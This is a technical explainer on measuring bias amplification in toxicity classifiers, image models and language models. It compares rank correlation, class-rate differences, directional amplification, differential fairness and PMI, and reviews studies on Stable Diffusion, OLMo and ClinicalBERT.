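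The false positive rate alone does not show which associations grow. "Idiot" has the highest rate, at 60%, yet its class rate falls. Only 50 comments use the word harmlessly, so the model wrongly flags 30, fewer than the 40 toxic comments it misses. With "gay", the model wrongly flags 22 comments and misses 8, so the class rate rises. When most comments containing a term are harmless, a false positive rate as low as 7% for "gay" or 2% for "people" is enough for wrong flags to outnumber misses.

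The model's bias against comments containing "gay" could get much worse without changing the coefficient. The word is last in both lists, and it stays last until its count passes the 77 for "muslim". The model could flag 76 of the 150 comments containing "gay" and rho would still be 1. That is 51% of them, nearly double the rate in the labels, and it would mean wrongly flagging two in five harmless comments that contain the word.

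If the model went further and flagged every comment containing "gay", the term would climb from sixth place to third and rho would drop to 0.66, the same score as the random rule. From the coefficient alone, a tester could not tell a model that treats "gay" as proof of toxicity from one that has learned nothing.

In a longer list the effect of one term nearly vanishes. If a single term climbs m places and the terms it passes each drop one, the squared rank differences add up to m² + m, so

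rho = 1 − 6m(m + 1) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

If one term climbs ten places in a list of 50 and the others stay in the same order, rho is still 0.995. Word counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so a term in thirtieth place has to become 50% more common to reach twentieth. A classifier could therefore flag 50% more of the comments that contain some identity term, and rho would fall only from 1 to 0.995.

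The coefficient can even prefer an amplifying model to one that weakens every association. Suppose a cruder classifier catches half of the toxic comments and wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless ones, whatever words they contain. When the two error rates are the same for every term, the formula becomes

predicted class rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × labelled class rate

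Here the difference between the two rates is 0.4, so every gap between two terms is 40% as large as in the labels. The gap between "gay" and "people" falls from 17 points to 7. But the classifier flags 148 comments containing "women" and only 105 containing "idiot", so these two terms swap places in the ranking and rho is 0.94. Someone who picked the model with the higher coefficient would choose the one that exaggerates the bias.

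Something similar has happened with OLMo, an open language model. *How far can bias go?* compared OLMo's training texts with the texts it wrote about 220 occupations. For every type of prompt, the percentages of women in the training texts and the output had a strong Pearson correlation. Yet the output leaned further towards men than the training texts did. On average, an occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split in the training texts and 35 points away in the output.

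The study also tested two versions of OLMo that were further trained to follow instructions. Both wrote about women much more often, and they averaged 21 and 25 points from an even split. Their correlation with the original training texts was moderate to low. If a high correlation were a sign that a model had not amplified bias, the original OLMo would pass and the two later versions would look suspicious.

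### Why random flagging scores 0.66

The random rule flags terms in proportion to how common they are, so its list ranks them by their totals in the whole collection. The labelled list is similar, although a term's count there is its total multiplied by its class rate. In the example, the totals range from 150 comments with "gay" to 3,000 with "people", while the class rates of every term except "idiot" lie between 10% and 27%, so the totals mostly decide the order. Only "idiot" has a class rate high enough to rank it above more common words. Without it, the random rule would put the other five terms in exactly the labelled order, and its correlation would be 1.

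In real collections, too, people write "women" more often than "lesbians" in toxic comments because they write it more often in general. Ranking words by count therefore mainly ranks them by how common they are in general, and any model that flags a broad sample of comments will reproduce much of that ranking.

Using the counts instead of the ranks would not help. In the example, Pearson's coefficient on the counts is 0.82 for the random rule, which is higher than its rho. "People" has by far the largest count in both lists, and the agreement on that word outweighs the disagreement about "idiot".

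### Low scores from near-ties

A low coefficient sometimes means that the model has distorted its data, but rarer terms can also change order between two lists for trivial reasons. Kilgarriff objected that rho treats all differences in rank alike. If "the" is the most common word in one collection and only the third most common in another, the two are probably very different kinds of writing. If "bread" ranks 400th in one and 500th in the other, the difference means nothing, but rho gives it far more weight because 100 places is more than two.

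The reason is that counts bunch together towards the bottom of a list. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to estimating properties of words such as their familiarity, similarly warns that Spearman's coefficient gives more weight to possibly small differences around the most common value, while Pearson's gives more weight to the extremes. For word counts, the most common values are low because most words are rare.

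Rho can be low even when the counts change little. Suppose six terms occur in 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 of the comments labelled toxic, and in 10, 12, 8, 11, 9 and 7 of those the model flags. No count changes by more than two, and both sets of counts total 57, but rho is 0.60, lower than the random rule's score in the earlier example. Many terms in Dhara and Sheth's small test set would have counts like these.

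Kilgarriff's figures suggest that near-ties matter in practice too. In the mixtures of newspaper articles and articles from *Accountancy*, rho was right 84% of the time with the 40 most common words but only 76% of the time with 320 or 640. Chi-square improved over the same range, from 82% to 88%. The extra words evidently contained useful information, but small differences in rank seem to have obscured it in rho. The other two sets of mixtures did not show this pattern, so it may depend on the texts.

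### Low scores from different texts

The two lists can also disagree because they describe different collections, as in the election-year example. Kilgarriff compared five British newspapers and found that the *Guardian* and the *Independent* were the most alike, but the words that distinguished the *Guardian* included "romania", "ceausescu" and "christmas", while those for the *Independent* included "conference", "conservative" and "blackpool". The *Guardian* articles came from the Christmas of the Romanian revolution, and the *Independent* articles came from the time of a Conservative Party conference in Blackpool.

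The best study of this problem is about images. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) examined whether Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, exaggerates the link between gender and occupation in its training data. They started by asking why a model would exaggerate patterns in its data when training rewards it for fitting that data.

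The training data were captioned images from the web. For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues took 500 images whose captions mentioned it. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They classified the people in both sets as men or women with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and discarded any image where its confidence was below 90%.

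For each occupation, they measured amplification as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. If 25% of engineers in the training images are women but only 10% in the generated ones, the result is 40 − 25 = 15 points. They left out occupations that leaned towards men in one set and women in the other, and averaged the rest.

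The first result was 12.57 points, which looks like severe amplification. However, 59.5% of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions also mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected. For mechanics, they stated the person's gender in 68% of the images showing women and 30% of those showing men. Across all occupations, captions tended to mention women's gender less often when more of the images showed women (a correlation of −0.46).

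A prompt that doesn't mention gender corresponds to a caption that doesn't mention it. Among the training images of engineers with such captions, only 10% showed women, the same as in the generated images. The model had reproduced that proportion, and the apparent amplification came from including pictures labelled "female engineer" in the training count when the prompts did not specify gender.

Other differences were less obvious. In the captions, "president" could mean the head of a business association, a cricket board or a basketball team's operations. Given the bare word, Stable Diffusion usually drew the leader of a country, often the United States. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompt in wording and meaning. The measured amplification shrank at each step:

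| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |

Finally, they reversed the approach and used the original captions as prompts, so that the wording matched exactly. Amplification fell to 0.68 points. Rewording the captions gave similar results, so the model was not just reproducing memorised pictures.

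The last figure is a little too favourable because it includes captions that state gender, such as "female mechanic". For these, the model only has to follow instructions, and it produced the stated gender 98% of the time. On captions that did not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The 4.35 points in the table also combine prompts with very different results, such as 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the remaining amplification. They suspect subtler differences between captions and prompts, and point out that part of the bias may come from the component that processes the prompt, whose training data are not public.

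The pictures are still unbalanced, and a short prompt for an engineer produces nine men for every woman. But the study undermines the claim that the model added most of this bias to what it had learned. The results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Women made up 9% of the attorneys in pictures generated from "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% in those from "A photo of an attorney at work".

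*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) repeated two published tests of gender bias in language models after rewording the prompts to make gender more prominent. The scores changed significantly, and in some cases the bias reversed. The same doubt applies to the OLMo result. The model completed sentences such as "On a typical day, the nurse ...", and nobody has checked how much its apparent amplification would shrink if the comparison used only training texts of that kind.

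### Making the test more reliable

The simplest way to avoid comparing different texts is to take both lists from the same held-out set, as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) does for image classifiers. This isn't possible with Stable Diffusion, which generates new images, but it is always possible with a text classifier if someone labels enough texts.

The random baseline corrects for the agreement that comes from common words, but a single run can be misleading. If "idiot" ranked just above "muslim" in one run of the six-term example, the rule would score 0.83 instead of 0.66. The tester should run the rule perhaps a thousand times, each time flagging as many comments as the model does, and compare the model's score with the whole range of results.

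It is also useful to know how well two lists from the same collection agree. To measure this, Kilgarriff and Salkie, in *Corpus similarity and homogeneity via word frequency*, randomly divide a collection's texts into two halves and compare the halves' word counts. They repeat this with new random halves, ten times in their main experiment, and average the results. The average shows how much two lists differ even when their texts are of the same kind.

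Kilgarriff argues that a similarity score between two corpora means nothing unless we also know how similar each corpus is to itself. On a chi-square scale where higher numbers mean less alike, two halves of the *Guardian* scored 3.92, and the *Guardian* and the *Independent* scored 4.11, so the two papers were almost as similar as the *Guardian* was to itself. Two halves of the *British Medical Journal* scored 8.08, so a score of 8 between that journal and another corpus would be unremarkable.

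In a frequent-term comparison, the correlation between random halves of the same collection is normally the highest score to expect. If random halves of the labelled toxic comments correlate at only 0.85, a tester who compares training labels with predictions on new texts should draw no conclusion from a score of 0.85. The lists must come from samples of similar size, because smaller samples agree less well. Kilgarriff therefore compared a random half of one collection with a random half of the other. When labels and predictions come from the same held-out texts, the score can exceed the correlation between random halves, because the two lists share most of their comments and the random halves share none. The correlation between halves then shows only whether there are enough comments to produce a stable ranking.

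Neither of these shows how uncertain the model's own score is. The tester can estimate that uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the held-out comments, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. Each comment keeps its label and its prediction. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The interval is wide when terms have similar counts, because their ranks change from sample to sample.

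The sampling has to use whole texts rather than single words. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from British fiction. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times, and a chi-square test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 1 in 10,000. But all 408 uses by men were in a single book. When the researchers resampled whole texts, the probability was 0.78, so the difference is not evidence that men and women use the name at different rates.

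To see how common this problem was, Lijffijt and colleagues split 400 works of fiction at random into two groups of 200, and did so 500 times. Any difference between the groups was then an accident, and a sound test should give probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the chi-square test, 57.6% of the 3,302 words they checked failed this requirement, including some of the most common. For the bootstrap on whole texts only 3.6% failed, all of them rare or concentrated in a few texts. (This is an objection to chi-square as a test of significance. Kilgarriff used it only as a measure of distance, and also warned against using it to test significance.)

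Counting each comment once, however often it repeats a word, removes the worst of the "Matilda" problem. Comments still aren't independent when many come from one argument or one author, so it is safer then to resample whole discussions. A narrow interval also doesn't rule out bias. In the six-term example, a larger sample would bring the interval closer to 1, but the model would still flag too many comments about gay people.

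The last improvement is to compare identity terms on their own. Toxicity detectors often rely on the presence of particular words, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) gives swear words and mentions of identity as examples. In a combined list, swear words and ordinary vocabulary can keep the coefficient high even when the identity terms change position. A separate list of identity terms, fixed before anyone looks at the predictions, avoids this problem and also includes terms too rare to make the top fifty.

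Using a separate list still does not make the coefficient informative. "Women", "black", "muslim" and "gay" come in the same order by label, by the trained classifier and by the random rule, so both the classifier and the rule score 1. With only four terms, a randomly shuffled list would also score 1 once in 24 tries. The list becomes useful when the tester prints the counts beside the ranks. For "gay", the counts are 40 by label and 54 by prediction, out of the same 150 comments. With 22 comments wrongly flagged and 8 missed, a bootstrap of that difference would put the excess at roughly 3 to 25 comments.

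## Measures that compare rates instead of ranks

A frequent-term comparison already provides most of the numbers needed to measure amplification directly. For each term, the tester subtracts the class rate in the labels from the class rate in the predictions. The only other number needed is the total number of texts that contain the term. Researchers have published more elaborate measures, mostly for images and tables of personal records, but several of them can give the wrong answer on text.

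### Subtracting the class rates

This is the change in class rate, in percentage points, for three of the rules applied earlier to the six-term example:

| Term | Trained classifier | Cruder classifier | Random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | −0.2 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| idiot | −4.0 | −38.0 | −70.0 |
| women | +0.2 | +2.8 | −2.0 |
| black | +5.2 | +0.4 | −6.0 |
| muslim | +5.7 | −2.0 | −10.0 |
| gay | +9.3 | −6.0 | −16.7 |
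| Mean of the four identity terms | +5.1 | −1.2 | −8.7 |

The rank correlations for these rules were 1, 0.94 and 0.66. In this example, the higher the correlation, the more the rule strengthens the link between identity terms and toxicity.

The subtraction needs one adjustment, because some of the cruder classifier's increase for "women" arises from its flagging more comments overall. The tester can remove this effect by also subtracting the change for the whole collection. If about 10% of all the comments are labelled toxic, the change for "people" is a fair approximation of that overall change, and the cruder classifier's figures become −1.2 for "women" and −10 for "gay". The trained classifier's figures barely change.

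Rare terms need an error margin. If the model wrongly flags b of the n texts containing a term and misses c, the standard error of the change is roughly

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For "women", the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 1.6 points. For "gay", it runs from about 2 to 16 points, which agrees with the bootstrap estimate. If "gay" had occurred in only 15 comments, with errors in the same proportions, the interval would run from −13 to 31 points, too wide to be useful.

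### The share of women among the cooks

The best-known measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping*, which tested two image models. One named the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, for 212 verbs. The other identified 66 kinds of object in pictures of men and women. For an activity or object o and a group g, the study defines a bias score:

b(o, g) = (images with both o and g) ÷ (images with o and any of the groups)

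In the training images, women were 66% of the people shown cooking, so the score for cooking and women was 0.66. In the model's predictions for new images, it was 0.84. The difference, 0.18, is the amplification for that pair. The overall figure is the sum of the differences for every pair whose training score exceeds an even share (0.5 for two groups), divided by the number of activities or objects.

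Mean amplification for verbs was 0.050, although fewer than half of the verbs (46%) showed any. Among verbs that leaned strongly towards one gender in the training data, with scores above 0.7, the score rose by 0.072 on average. For example, men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training images and 100% in the predictions. Mean amplification was smaller for objects (the paper gives both 0.036 and 0.032), but two-thirds of the objects showed some.

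The score is the share of an activity's mentions that involve a given group, while a class rate is the share of a term's mentions that fall in the class. The two can disagree badly. Applying the 2017 measure to the six-term example means treating the four identity terms as the groups and toxicity as the activity. The labels give 300 toxic mentions, 40% of them of "women", 27% of "black", 20% of "muslim" and 13% of "gay". Only "women" and "black" exceed the even share of 25%, so only they count. In the predictions their shares are 34% and 30%, and the measure comes to −0.03.

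A negative result is supposed to mean that the model has reduced the bias. Here the share for "women" fell only because the model flagged many more comments containing the other three words. The formula also leaves out "gay" and "muslim", whose class rates rose most.

### Separating two kinds of error

*Directional Bias Amplification* found the same fault in the original image results. Men made up about 71% of the people in the object dataset but appeared in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The 2017 measure classified ovens as a male object because men appeared in more than half of those pictures. When the model strengthened the association with women, the measure recorded a drop in bias of 0.10.

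For example, suppose 30 of the 90 people in one group are painting, and 20 of the 30 people in another. Painting is twice as common in the second group, but 60% of the painters are in the first group because it is larger. A model that labels everyone in the second group a painter, and nobody in the first, exaggerates the association between painting and the second group as much as possible, yet it scores −0.6 on the 2017 measure.

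The measure also ignores groups with less than an even share of an activity, which makes its value erratic. Suppose 40 of the 50 people in one group are painting and 10 of the 50 in another. A model that labels the first group correctly but labels nobody in the second a painter scores 0.2. A model that labels the second group correctly but labels everybody in the first a painter scores only 0.033. Yet each model makes ten errors, all in the direction of the existing association.

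The last objection concerns models that predict the group as well as the activity. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in training to 83% in the predictions. This could mean that the model predicted keyboards too often in pictures of men, or that it predicted men too often when a picture showed a keyboard. The second explanation turned out to be right, so the part of the model to fix was the prediction of gender, not the object detector. When a picture showed a keyboard, the model predicted a man 78% of the time instead of 70%. When a picture showed a man, it predicted a keyboard less often than it should have (0.20% of the time instead of 0.32%).

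The replacement therefore has two versions. For each pair of a group and a task, such as recognising painting, one computes a difference:

- Group to task: P(predicted task | true group) − P(true task | true group)
- Task to group: P(predicted group | true task) − P(true group | true task)

Here P(x | y) is the share of cases with y that also have x. The difference keeps its sign if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, and switches sign if less often. The score is the average over all pairs. In the painting examples, the model that scored −0.6 gets a group-to-task score of 0.33, and the two that scored 0.2 and 0.033 both get 0.1.

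To check that the two versions separate the errors, the researchers masked the people in the images and retrained the model, five times for each condition. When people are hidden, gender has less chance to influence which objects the model reports, and the model is more likely to rely on the objects to guess gender. As expected, the group-to-task score fell from 0.001 to −0.005, and the task-to-group score rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The 2017 measure, which mixes the two, rose from 0.010 to 0.019, so someone using it alone could conclude that hiding people's gender had only made the model more biased.

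A text classifier is an easier case because it predicts only the class. Anyone can see whether a comment contains the word "gay", so there is no task-to-group error to measure, only the change in class rate. All four identity terms in the example have labelled class rates above the 10% average, so no sign needs reversing, and the directional score is +0.051.

That score still depends on the decision threshold. The original object model reported men in 75.6% of the images when they were in 71.2%. Adjusting the threshold to make these shares match lowered the 2017 score from 0.040 to 0.001. *Men Also Like Shopping* had proposed a more complicated remedy, which adjusts all the predictions together to keep each object's gender ratio within 0.05 of its training value, but that only lowered the score to 0.021. Most of the measured amplification was therefore a general tendency to report men, much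 like the cruder classifier's tendency to flag texts. A tester should set the threshold on separate data so that the model flags about as many texts as people did.

Amplification scores also depend on chance. The researchers trained three kinds of image model five times each to recognise two facial attributes, and the scores varied so much between runs that they could not say which kind was fairer. Yet 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed reported a fairness measure without error bars.

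The rule for reversing signs can give misleading results for terms whose labelled rate of toxicity is close to the overall rate. Suppose people labelled 9% of the comments containing some term as toxic, compared with 10% of all comments, and the model flags 20% of the comments containing the term. Because 9% is below the overall rate, the formula reverses the sign and gives −0.11, which counts as a reduction in bias, even though the model has introduced an association between the term and toxicity. The researchers recommend reporting each pair separately because averages across pairs can hide strong amplification, and this is essential for terms close to the overall rate.

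### Comparing ratios

A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, but the first doubles the number of people affected. *Differential Fairness* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares groups by the ratio of their rates. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. The measure, ε (epsilon), is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates for any possible outcome. If all groups have the same rates, ε is 0. A US guideline on employment discrimination treats a success rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact, and that 80% threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

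Amplification is then ε for the predictions minus ε for the labels. In the six-term example, "gay" has the highest labelled class rate of the four identity terms and "women" the lowest. The rate for "gay" is 2.2 times the rate for "women" in the labels and 2.95 times in the predictions. The values of ε are 0.80 and 1.08, so the amplification is 0.28, meaning the model widened the ratio by a third.

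Islam and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on four sets of personal records and measured amplification on held-out cases, with groups defined by combinations such as race and gender:

| Records | ε in the labels | ε in the predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.54 | 0.74 | +0.21 |
| Income in census data | 1.38 | 1.59 | +0.21 |
| Hospital admissions | 1.46 | 1.79 | +0.33 |
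| Home loans | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.01 |

In the hospital result, the largest ratio between groups grew by about 39%. None of these models classified text, and the results do not show how common amplification is. The results also depend on the model and the measure. *Directional Bias Amplification* found almost no amplification in the COMPAS tool's own scores when it compared two racial groups.

A ratio can fall while the difference between the same two rates rises or stays the same. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold raises two rates from 28% and 8% to 38% and 18%. The ratio drops from 3.5 to 2.1, so the measure shows a large reduction in bias, although the gap is still 20 percentage points. The measure can also show amplification when no group is worse off. If the trained classifier had left the rate for "gay" at 27% and cut the rate for "women" from 12% to 9%, amplification would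 have been 0.29, about the same as for the classifier that flags far too many comments about gay people.

ε depends only on the two extreme groups, so the model could flag 35% of the comments containing "muslim", up from 20% in the labels, without changing the result. Small counts can also distort the extreme rates. If the model flags none of the 20 comments that contain some term, for example, the ratio is infinite. Islam and colleagues handle this by adding a small constant to every count. With a constant of 1, the rate becomes 1 in 22 instead of 0.

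The advantage of ε is that a low value for combinations of groups, such as race and gender together, guarantees a low value for women as a whole. Islam and colleagues prove that ε for such combinations is never lower than ε for race or gender alone. The guarantee does not cover amplification, which is a difference between two values of ε and can be zero for the combinations but positive for women as a whole.

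### Allowing for how common a term is

Aka and colleagues, who ranked image labels without human annotation, started from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists use to find words that belong together. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = ln(P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)))

The PMI of x and y is 0 if they are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Subtracting the PMI of "bike" and "man" from the PMI of "bike" and "woman" shows whether the label "bike" is more strongly associated with women or men. The overall frequency of "bike" cancels out, leaving the logarithm of the ratio between its rate given "woman" and its rate given "man", the same quantity that goes into ε.

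In practice PMI favours rare labels, because a label that occurs with one man and eight women has a high ratio by chance. The 100 labels with the largest gender gaps by PMI occurred in between 15 and 10,551 images each, and included "treggings" and "boho-chic". Kendall's tau-b favours common labels. Aka and colleagues used it to correlate two yes-or-no facts about each image, such as whether the model detected a woman and whether it detected a bike, rather than to compare two ranked lists. A rare label can have only a weak correlation of this kind with a very common one, even if every image with the rare label also has the common one. The top 100 labels by tau-b occurred in between 6,104 and 785,045 images each.

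Normalized PMI divides PMI by −ln P(x, y), which keeps it between −1 and 1. (Aka and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which flips the sign of the score.) The number of images containing each of its top 100 labels ranged from 34 to 270,748, so it found both rare and common labels. This makes it useful for searching thousands of terms that nobody has thought to check.

Normalized PMI, however, measures association in the predictions, so it cannot detect amplification on its own. A tester with labels can compute it for the labels and for the predictions, then subtract the first value from the second. If the six-term example comes from 10,000 comments, of which people labelled 1,000 toxic and the model flagged 1,000, the value for "gay" rises from 0.178 to 0.245 and the value for "black" from 0.097 to 0.165. Both increases are 0.068, although the class rate rose by 9.3 points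 for "gay" and only 5.2 for "black", because the normalization gives extra weight to the more common word. Normalized PMI helps in choosing which terms to examine, but class rates are easier to interpret once the terms have been chosen.

### Two numbers for one language model

Models that generate text have no held-out labels to compare with, so researchers compare the model's output with statistics from its training text. *How far can bias go?* did this for OLMo by sampling up to 100,000 training documents for each of 220 occupations and counting the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. It then collected more than three million responses from three versions of the model, using 23 prompts per occupation, and discarded those that contained words for both genders or neither.

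Besides the Pearson correlation, the study reports a mean difference, which is the percentage of women in the output minus the percentage in the training text, averaged over occupations:

| Version | Correlation with training text | Mean difference for women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Strong | −8.5 |
| Trained on example answers | Moderate to low | +10.5 |
| Also trained on preferred answers | Moderate to low | +27.1 |

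The correlation shows whether occupations with more women in the training text also tend to have more women in the output. The mean difference shows whether women are more or less common overall in the output than in the training text.

Neither the correlation nor the mean difference measures amplification by itself. If the share of women went from 30% to 10% in one occupation and from 70% to 90% in another, the correlation would be 1 and the mean difference 0, even though both stereotypes had become much stronger. The mean difference works fairly well for the original OLMo only because 192 of the 220 occupations leaned towards men or were even in the training text, so a fall in women's share usually meant a stronger lean.

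The average distance from an even split can also mislead. It was the same for the training text and the last version's output, even though women's share had risen sharply (a mean difference of +27). The increase was 52 points for occupations in the life and social sciences but only 7 for installation and repair, so women's share rose least in traditionally male trades. The comparison between versions is also imperfect because the original model completed sentences, while the other two answered questions.

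*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* also measures correlation. A straight line fitted to how often men and women appear with various concepts in the training images predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two image models. This is good evidence that the data matter, but amplification depends on the line's slope, not on how closely the points follow it. When both variables are percentages, a slope above 1 means that gaps are larger in the model than in the data. For the four identity terms in the six-term example, the slope is about 1.6.

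Measuring amplification in generated text also requires choosing what the output should match. *Directional Bias Amplification* had a language model fill in missing pronouns and occupations, and scored the same output against different references. For the influence of occupation on the choice between "he" and "she", amplification was 0.137 against an even split, 0.037 against Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment figures. Only the Wikipedia figure compares the output with part of the model's training text. Text classifiers are easier to judge because their labels provide an obvious reference.

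### When the signs disagree

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* compares only the direction of differences, not their size. ClinicalBERT is a language model trained on hospital notes. The audit took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", hid one word and recorded the probability the model assigned to particular words in the gap. It compared each probability with the one for "White male", then checked whether the word was more or less frequent in the notes on that group. If the two differences had opposite signs, it classed the finding as bias amplification.

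The word "refused", for example, occurred 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 7.8 times in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Of the audit's 32 statistically significant findings, 21 (66%) contradicted the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. The audit concludes that most of the bias came from the model and not from its training data.

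The audit's rule is a poor definition of amplification because it picks out only associations that change sign, and an association that grows keeps its sign. In the six-term example, all four identity terms have higher class rates than "people" both by label and by prediction, so the rule would find no amplification. If a model makes "refused" less likely for Black patients when the notes use it more often for them, the rule counts this as amplification, but by the directional measure the association has weakened so far that it has changed sign.

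A reversal is still worth knowing about because if the model's preferences run against the training text, word frequencies in that text cannot explain them, and rebalancing those frequencies may not help. But the evidence for a reversal is thin. If the two signs were unrelated, about 16 of 32 findings would disagree, and 21 or more would disagree about one time in 18. The paper's tables list only 17 significant findings. By the paper's own word frequencies, 13 of these go against the notes and three agree with them. The other can't be classified because it compares white women with white men, whom the frequency table does not separate.

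Five of the 13 depend on tiny differences. "Agitated" occurred 4.6 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.4 times for white patients. The audit calls these rates nearly equal, but its rule treats the difference like any other. Some counts also appear to be very small. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17, which suggests one use of a word adds 4.17 to the rate. If so, the finding on "agitated" for Hispanic men depends on one occurrence.

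The two sides also measure different things. The audit took each patient's race from hospital records, not from the wording of the notes. A note on a Black patient may not contain the word "Black", and a model that learns only from the wording cannot link the note to the patient's race unless something in the text indicates it. The comparison has the same weakness as the one between captions and prompts for Stable Diffusion, and would be stronger if it used only notes that state the patient's race.

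### Choosing a measure

For a text classifier with labelled held-out texts, the change in class rate, adjusted for any general change in flagging, is the best place to start. It uses the same texts on both sides, its units are easy to understand, and its errors can be traced to individual comments. The other measures suit different data or answer different questions:

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects |
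|---|---|---|
| Change in class rate | Labels and predictions for the same texts | A stronger or weaker link between one term and the class |
| Mean amplification (2017) | Labelled training data and predictions for similar data | A larger share for groups that already had more than an even share |
| Directional amplification | True and predicted tasks, true groups, and predicted groups for the task-to-group version | Growth of existing associations, with errors about task and group kept apart |
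| Difference in ε | Outcomes by group, in labels and predictions | A wider ratio between the two most extreme groups |
| Normalized PMI | Predictions only, or labels as well to measure change | Strong associations among both rare and common terms |
| Pearson correlation | A rate for each term or occupation in data and output | A similar pattern across items, whatever its strength |
| Mean difference | The same rates | An overall rise or fall |
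| Agreement of signs | The direction of each difference in data and output | Reversals |

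## Why a classifier can exceed the bias of its data

A classifier trained to match its labels can still be more biased than they are, because making the best guess for each text can mean flagging far too many texts of one kind. The excess can be larger when data is scarce, when a group is rare, when certain words are easy to recognise, or when new models are trained on the output of old ones. Most experiments on these causes used images or tables of personal records, so some of their results may not hold for text.

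### The decision rule

Suppose people labelled 60% of the comments containing some term as toxic, and nothing else in those comments helps the model distinguish the toxic ones from the harmless ones. The model gives each comment a score of 0.6. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, so the share marked toxic rises from 60% in the data to 100% in the predictions.

The score is a correct estimate, and flagging every comment is the most accurate policy available because it is right 60% of the time. The model could instead flag each comment at random with a probability of 0.6. That would keep the share of comments flagged at 60%, but the predictions would match the labels only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

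The same rule can erase a weaker association. If people labelled 40% of the comments containing the term as toxic, and 10% of other comments, a model that used only the presence of the term would flag no comments in either group, and the 30-point gap would shrink to zero. In most collections only a minority of comments are toxic, even among those that mention a particular group, so thresholding may often weaken an association.

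Real comments contain other evidence, which makes the effect less extreme. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are toxic and, based on their wording, the model scores 80 of the 100 at 0.7 and the other 20 at 0.2. It then flags 80. If it instead scored half of the comments at 0.9 and half at 0.3, it would flag 50 and weaken the association. A model that could perfectly separate toxic from non-toxic comments would flag 60.

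Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated the size of this effect for two classes whose measurements follow bell curves. Their measure of amplification is the share of all cases that the model puts in a class minus the share labelled in it, so it does not compare groups or terms. If p is the labelled share of the larger class and D is the distance between the two class averages, in units of the spread within each class, the most accurate classifier exceeds p by

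1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ D

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If 75% of cases belong to the larger class and D is 2, the classifier puts 79% of cases there. If D is only 0.5, it puts 99% there. When the classes are of equal size, the excess is zero. The formula works reasonably well on a set of diabetes records, where it predicts an excess of 9 points and the actual excess was 8. Leino and colleagues call this part of the bias unavoidable, because removing it makes the predictions less accurate.

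### Noisy labels

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a related effect. Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers labeled 65% of new arrays "more sad".

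To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the same kind of model on other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Labelled "more sad" | Predicted "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 53% | 100% |

The last three sets have the same lean and differ only in how noisy they are. Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the best estimate for every array is a 53% chance of "more sad", and the decision rule always picks "more sad". People's answers contain some information, so the result falls in between.

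Labels for toxic comments are also noisy, because raters often disagree, so something similar could happen with text. But this experiment measured a lean across all the arrays and did not test whether noise strengthens the link between a class and one group.

Some models reproduce the noise in their labels without amplifying it. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort 50,000 pictures into animals and objects after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The most accurate rule would label every cat an animal, since 70% of them still had that label. The network labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects and made few such mistakes with other animals, although no training label identified the cats.

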